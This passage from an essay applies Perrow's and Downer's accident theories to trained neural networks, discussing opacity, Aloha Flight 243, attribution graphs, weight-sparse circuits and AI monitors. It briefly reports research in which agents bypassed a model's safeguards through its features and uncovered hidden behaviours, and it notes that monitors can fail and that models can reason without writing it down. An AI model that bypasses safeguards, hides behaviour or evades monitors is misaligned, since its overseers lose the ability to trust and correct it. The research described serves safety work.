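This is arguably a mild kind of opacity, because an analyst can look up any word in the model and calculate exactly what removing it would do. The philosopher John Zerilli, whom Søgaard discusses, calls large linear models intelligible because people can inspect them piece by piece, even if they cannot grasp the whole at once. Søgaard replies that linearity cannot be what makes a model intelligible, since many small nonlinear models are easy to understand. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that the opacity is mild, because a huge Naive Bayes model has an explanation that is only too long to remember, whereas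 researchers often do not know what the individual parts of a neural network contribute.

The example therefore shows that a system can be opaque without interactions. Interactions probably still make neural networks more opaque, because a neuron is harder to describe if its effect depends on what many other neurons are doing.

Training-opacity can occur even in a model with one weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards a target with each example:

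new w = w + 0.5 × (target − w).

If the targets are 1 and then 3, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. In the opposite order, it moves to 1.5 and then to 1.25. Someone who has the examples but no record of their order cannot predict which value training will produce, even though the model has only one weight and therefore no interactions between weights. They could try both orders of two examples, but with millions of examples and repeated passes through the data, they would need a full record of the training, which might itself be too long for anyone to understand.

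### Interaction without opacity

Søgaard also describes a small decision tree, a set of nested rules, that labels red cylinders and blue boxes 1 and red boxes and blue cylinders 0. The label depends entirely on how colour and shape combine, but the interaction is linear in Perrow's sense, like that of the safe with two keys. A better test is a system that people understand well but still surprises them.

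Williams and Yampolskiy give a good example from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers had begun to use adaptive controllers, which keep updating their estimates of how the system they control responds. Some of these controllers ran smoothly for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then became stable again, a behavior engineers called "bursting".

A simplified controller shows how it happens. Suppose a plant's temperature follows the rule

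temperature = a × heating + b,

where a is really 3 and b is really 4. While the heating stays at 2, the temperature is 10. Those readings also fit a = 1 and b = 8, so nothing prevents the controller's estimates from drifting to these wrong values. If the controller then needs a temperature of 13, it sets the heating to 5, and the actual temperature is 19. The controller overcorrects, the readings begin to vary, and this variation gives it enough information to find the right values again.

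Bursting passes the three tests. The controller's estimates, its corrections and a long calm period combined to cause it, nobody had planned for this, and an operator who had never seen it would not have understood it. It also occurred only when the controller was running a real plant, so designers could not find it beforehand. But engineers can now explain it briefly and completely. The accident at Three Mile Island also shows that a complex interaction need not remain opaque.

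The Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a more extreme case. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. The rules involve no chance or hidden information.

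Almost every starting pattern of five or fewer connected cells settles down within ten steps. One five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, takes 1,103 steps and ends with 116 live cells. Conway, who wrote the rules, suspected that no pattern could grow forever and offered a $50 prize to anyone who could settle the question. Before the end of the year, a team led by Bill Gosper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the prize with a pattern that sends out a new moving shape every 30 steps. Mathematicians later proved that no general method can predict whether a given pattern will eventually die out.

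Whether the Game of Life is also opaque depends on what counts as an explanation. Anyone can trace a cell's state back to its neighbours one step earlier, and theirs to the step before. But perhaps the only way to explain why the R-pentomino ends with 116 live cells is to go through all 1,103 steps. Someone who wants a shorter explanation might call the game opaque, so bursting is the clearer example.

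Opacity and interactive complexity can therefore occur together or separately:

| | Unplanned interactions that baffle people | No such interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **People can explain the behaviour** | Bursting, Three Mile Island | A small decision tree |
| **People cannot explain the behaviour** | A model that collapses after 1,000 successful edits | A huge Naive Bayes classifier |

A black box could belong in either cell of the bottom row. To decide which, researchers need evidence about its parts, such as the results of ablating them separately and together.

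### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

A lack of knowledge can also cause an accident without several failures coinciding. The sociologist Downer bases this argument on the accident to Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, on April 28, 1988. An eighteen-foot strip of the fuselage tore away at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant fell to her death and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the plane.

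Boeing had designed the fuselage to survive a rupture. Metal straps divided its skin into panels ten inches square. A strap was supposed to redirect any crack that reached it, so that a small flap would open and release the air pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew that early 737s could develop cracks around their rivets, but they believed these would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them.

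On this aircraft, the layers of aluminium had not bonded properly, and salt water had seeped between them. Corrosion pushed the layers apart and stressed the rivets. Tiny cracks formed along a row of rivets, then quickly joined into a single crack longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not contain.

Boeing's tests had supported the engineers' beliefs. The company had pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, or twice its intended life, without producing major cracks. It had also driven two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section to imitate debris from a broken engine, and the skin had flapped open as planned. But the first test used a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory, while the aircraft over Hawaii was 19 years old, badly bonded and exposed to salt air. Boeing designed the blade test on the belief that engine debris would cause the largest ruptures,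 so it could not show what would happen when many small cracks joined.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a technological assumption that proves false even though people had good reasons to believe it. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) explains why more testing cannot rule out such accidents. The number of factors that might affect a result is potentially infinite, but testers can control only a finite number. His example is a bacterium that a German company had altered to turn plant waste into alcohol. Early safety tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon tested the bacterium in soil that contained other micro-organisms, wheat plants died within two weeks.

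It is debatable whether the Aloha accident was unavoidable. The official investigators criticised the airline's maintenance, while the airline replied that it had followed all the regulator's instructions. Downer argues that the cracks looked like a warning only in hindsight, because inspectors did not know how to interpret them. This resembles Perrow's defence of the operators at Three Mile Island and has a similar weakness, since a more cautious airline might have repaired the cracks without knowing how they could join.

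### Normal accidents and epistemic accidents

Downer compares the two kinds of accident on five points:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictability** | Nobody can foresee it | Nobody can foresee it |
| **Where it is likely** | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| **Recurrence** | Unlikely to recur | Likely to recur |
| **Established knowledge** | Rarely challenges it | Challenges it |
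| **Lessons** | Few | Many |

Downer argues that normal accidents are unpredictable because of structure and probability. A plant with billions of possible coincidences will eventually have a disastrous one, but probably not the same one twice. Epistemic accidents are unpredictable because of the limits of knowledge, and they can happen again wherever people rely on the same false belief. In 1954, two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months because stress at the corners of their square windows had caused cracks. The first had fallen into the sea, and investigators could not find the cause in time to prevent the second accident.

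People therefore learn different things from the two kinds of accident. Engineers already knew that valves stick, so they learned little about valves from the one that stuck at Three Mile Island. The Aloha accident changed their understanding of how a fuselage cracks, and airlines then changed how they maintained their aircraft.

These categories overlap more than the table shows. Downer holds that Aloha 243 was not a normal accident, because a single major part, the fuselage, failed from a known cause. But if each crack counts as a failure, the accident passes all three tests, because many failures combined in a way that nobody expected and inspectors did not recognise. The verdict depends on what counts as a part, as it did for the chat assistant that confused two kinds of bat. A false belief can also make an interaction surprising, as it did at the chemical plant whose engineers misunderstood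 their reformer.

### Which idea fits failures of trained models better?

Failures of trained models resemble Downer's epistemic accidents in that the technology is new, the failures recur, and researchers learn from them. For example, researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in many models, and it changed what they believed about fine-tuning.

The recurrence of a failure is weaker evidence for Downer's idea than it first appears, because a complex interaction among working parts of a network can also recur whenever the network receives a similar input. What people learn from the failure is better evidence.

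Image classifiers are one of the clearest matches for Downer's idea. Changes too slight for a casual observer to notice can make a classifier misidentify a picture, and sometimes changing one pixel is enough. Williams and Yampolskiy cite Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that classifiers rely partly on patterns that help to identify objects but that people cannot see. Someone who saw a classifier succeed on thousands of new photographs had good reason to assume, wrongly, that it was using roughly the same features as a person. The same weakness appeared in many networks. Researchers learned to train classifiers that avoid these invisible patterns, but those classifiers are somewhat less accurate.

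The GPT-4o update is closer to Perrow's idea, because OpenAI already knew sycophancy was a risk and several changes probably combined to cause it.

Downer's idea also assumes that people started with a well-founded belief. Boeing's engineers had formulas for the strength of aluminium, decades of experience with metal aircraft and a specific theory of how cracks grow. Developers have no comparable theory of which features a network will learn. A failure nobody had thought about, such as subliminal learning, is different from one that a good theory had ruled out.

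In a footnote, Downer describes the transformation processes in Perrow's theory as "known unknowns" because engineers know they do not fully understand them, whereas epistemic accidents come from things engineers believe they understand. Developers admit that they cannot fully explain their networks, so the inside of a network is more like Perrow's chemical reactions than Boeing's aluminium.

Downer's idea works better for beliefs about testing. A company can admit that it does not understand a network's features and still release the model because it trusts the test results. If it used only programming questions to test a model fine-tuned on insecure code, it would repeat the mistake of testing the bacterium in sterile soil. But this trust is not always well founded enough to meet Downer's definition. Downer attributes the safety of modern airliners partly to tens of millions of flights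 in aircraft similar enough in design that old lessons still apply. AI developers often replace a model within months, and its successor may have learned different features.

Opacity makes it harder to gain that kind of experience, even where a failure has a single cause. Maas points out that operators of an opaque system may not know what a near-accident would look like. After Aloha 243, inspectors knew what a row of tiny cracks around rivets could mean, but developers often cannot tell whether a neural network's slightly odd answer is a harmless slip or an early sign of a wider fault.

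## Would a network stop being interactively complex if people understood it better?

Whether better understanding would make a neural network less interactively complex depends on whether Perrow's term describes only a system or also the people who deal with it. Researchers may one day understand a network much better without changing any of its weights, just as inspectors learned from the Aloha accident while the older 737s still had the same rivets and straps.

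### Two readings of Perrow

Perrow's words support both readings. He calls interactive complexity a characteristic of a system, which suggests that it depends only on how the parts connect. On this structural reading, explaining the accident at Three Mile Island did not make the plant less complex.

But Perrow also defines complex interactions as unfamiliar or unexpected, and as hidden or hard to understand immediately. An interaction has to be unfamiliar to someone. On this relational reading, interactive complexity depends on both the system and the people who run it, so the same plant could be more complex for a new crew than for an experienced one.

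The three tests draw on both readings. Whether several parts combined depends on the system, but whether people understood the combination in time depends partly on the people. An interaction counts as complex only if it passes all three tests, so knowledge alone could make it linear, as it does for the crane operator who sees the load about to fall.

The two readings also differ less than they seem to, because Perrow counts operators and procedures among a system's components. When a crew learns to recognise a dangerous combination, a component of the system has changed, even though the physical equipment is the same.

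### How systems became more linear

Perrow thought that many production processes probably started out complex and tightly coupled, and improved as experience led to better designs, equipment and procedures. In a passage of his book that How We Learn Reading Room reproduces, he writes that better organisation and "technological fixes" reduced both complexity and coupling in air traffic control. But in *Accidents, Normal*, he says only that separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling. Controllers not only learned about crowded skies but also changed where aircraft flew, which left fewer ways for one flight to disturb another.

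The jet engine is a clearer case of structural change. Engineers achieved greater linearity by replacing the piston engine with a different machine, rather than by studying the piston engine until it no longer surprised them.

These examples show that redesign can reduce complexity, but not what knowledge alone would have done, because the redesigns happened as people gained experience. The chemical plant with the misunderstood reformer is better evidence of the effect of knowledge. An engineer there wrote that the failure would not have occurred if the staff had known beforehand what they knew afterwards. They had learned any temperature above 900°F was too hot, and they could stay below that limit even before the plant had installed all the changes he recommended.

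But he feared this knowledge would fade as people left. He also wrote that a system complex enough to require "superhuman operators" needs some modification. In the discussion of his paper, another engineer said older plants were hard to control too, so years of experience had not solved the problem.

An interaction can therefore become linear for people who learn how it works, but it may still baffle their successors. Redesigning the system can remove the interaction for everyone. AI researchers are trying both approaches, by studying existing networks and by training simpler ones.

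### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic build these graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first train a second network to imitate the output of the model's ordinary neurons, using features of which only a few are active at a time. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. For a particular prompt, they then copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions in the text, and add error terms to correct for what the imitation gets wrong. The resulting "replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

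With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the answer "Austin", it contributes 2 to that feature. If a feature for state capitals contributes another 1.2, Texas accounts for about 63 percent of the total of 3.2. The graph shows such contributions from the prompt to the answer, and a program removes the least important ones.

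For the prompt about Dallas, the graph for Claude also led through Texas to Austin. The replacement model might use different steps from the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this path in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside the two-step one. They found several parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied.

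### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases, they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the imitation is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on a small 18-layer model, using prompts that the model answered correctly but without high confidence. Without error terms to correct its output, the imitation chose the same next token as the model in half the cases. Nobody can interpret the error terms. The original graphs also showed what information moved between words, but not why the model moved it. In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic added a method for explaining attention patterns.

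Another reason is size, since a graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes and loses 20 percent of the behaviour explained, but it can still leave tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model faithfully. They also warn that their method would very likely miss computation that matters for safety.

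An attribution graph covers only the features that are active on its prompt, so it can't show what would happen if a different prompt activated a new combination. Researchers could instead look at the weights between all the features, but interference weights make those weights harder to interpret than an attribution graph.

By late 2026, attribution graphs had not produced a complete account of any large model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by dividing them into components. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards more immediate safety work, such as catching misbehaviour as it happens and finding its causes. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The team changed its focus because of urgent needs as well as the difficulty of the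 original goal, so the change isn't evidence that full understanding is impossible.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow. There is some reason for optimism, though, because Cammarata and others have found most neurons understandable, and Arora and colleagues can trace circuits through neurons without building a replacement model.

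### Training a network with fewer connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried the other approach at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They gradually reduced how many weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

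They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they used a pruning program to search for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted text about equally well.

One task was to end quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar units) and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers which kind it is. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the place where the text ends. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even here most of their connections have nothing to do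 with the task.

Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list in code with one closing bracket or two. It produces a signal at each opening bracket, averages this signal over all the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list has two opening brackets, so after ten tokens the average is 0.2 and the model correctly outputs two closing brackets. After 40 tokens the average is only 0.05, so the model wrongly outputs one.

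Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full model. They also correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could cause the opposite error. Dense models of similar ability made the first error on long lists too, so studying the simpler network revealed a weakness in ordinary ones.

This approach is comparable to replacing the piston engine, because it removes connections instead of explaining them. Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that it ensures a model has no interference weights, but "at a terrible cost". Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a given model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same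 number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-3 has thousands of times as many.

They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones, but they propose using sparse models to study dense ones. They have trained some sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed a quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other kind of mark. This is an early result on very simple tasks.

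### Checking the simpler circuits

A small circuit is useful only if the model really works that way. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on three language tasks and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the pruning program also found a circuit for a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The pruned model was more than 95 percent accurate with only about 30 nodes, although there was no reason to expect the original model to have learned this rule.

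Some circuits also failed on new inputs that the full model could handle. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned it using only prompts in which the names had different genders. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 percent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. They apparently chose the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori blames the pruning program, not sparse training, and adds that setting removed nodes to zero instead of their averages may have made the problem worse. Still, anyone who used one of these circuits to predict how the full model would handle two names of the same gender would probably have been wrong.

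Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights without choosing a task in advance. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25 percent. On new text, about 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 10 percent in another had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparse training helped, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short rule that passed.

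### Understanding in time

For an interaction to stop counting as complex under Perrow's definition, people have to understand it while they can still prevent harm. An explanation afterwards, like the one investigators gave for Three Mile Island, isn't enough.

Someone who acts on a single answer may have only seconds to examine it. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, the overall picture in an attribution graph is usually clear within one to two hours, and that checking it takes longer. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. At one hour per graph, examining a million answers a day would take 125,000 people working eight-hour days, and each graph would explain only one token of an answer.

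People do not need to diagnose an event that they can predict. The crane operator may never have seen a cable break over a boiler, but he knows enough about cables, heavy loads and boilers to understand what would happen. Similarly, a developer who knows how the bracket circuit works can predict its mistake on a long list that nobody has tried, and either retrain the model or warn its users.

This is a better standard for neural networks than explaining one answer at a time, but it is harder to meet. People need to know which combinations of neurons will cause trouble, as well as what each neuron does. In a large model, a complete list of possible interactions would be too long to use unless some method could pick out the dangerous ones.

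Understanding a network better can still gradually reduce its interactive complexity. Once people learn to predict one kind of interaction, it no longer surprises them, even if many others still can. But some of this knowledge may no longer apply once developers replace the network.

### Would an AI system's understanding count?

AI systems could do much of this work faster than people. *Circuit Oracle*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes AI agents that read attribution graphs and test what they find. The agents looked for misleading features in classifiers, extracted knowledge that models had been trained to hide, and altered features to bypass a model's safeguards. On all three tasks, they did at least as well as specialised methods that did not use the graphs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a Claude agent or a simple similarity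 search to choose which neurons to study, and found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

On the structural reading, neither a person's understanding nor an AI system's would make a difference. On the relational reading, an AI system's understanding could count if the AI helped to run the network and could act on that understanding. Industrial plants already use automatic devices that respond faster than people can. If an AI monitor detected a dangerous combination and blocked the network's answer, the combination would not have been hidden from the system as a whole.

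The engineer's remark about superhuman operators is a strong objection. If only a superhuman monitor can keep a network safe, the network may need a simpler design, however good the monitor is. The people in charge would also have to rely on the monitor's reports, which are indirect information, like the indicator light for the relief valve.

A monitor is also another part that can fail. Perrow cites Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that the extra components engineers added to protect nuclear plants were also a main source of failures affecting several parts at once. An AI monitor trained on much the same data as the network it watches could miss the same unusual combination that the network misses, which would be a common-mode failure.

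People can reduce this risk by testing the monitor's explanations. Some of the AI-written rules in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study contained small mistakes, but the researchers accepted a rule only if it correctly predicted a weight's effects on new text. Explanations of rare combinations are harder to test, because researchers first have to find an input that produces that combination.
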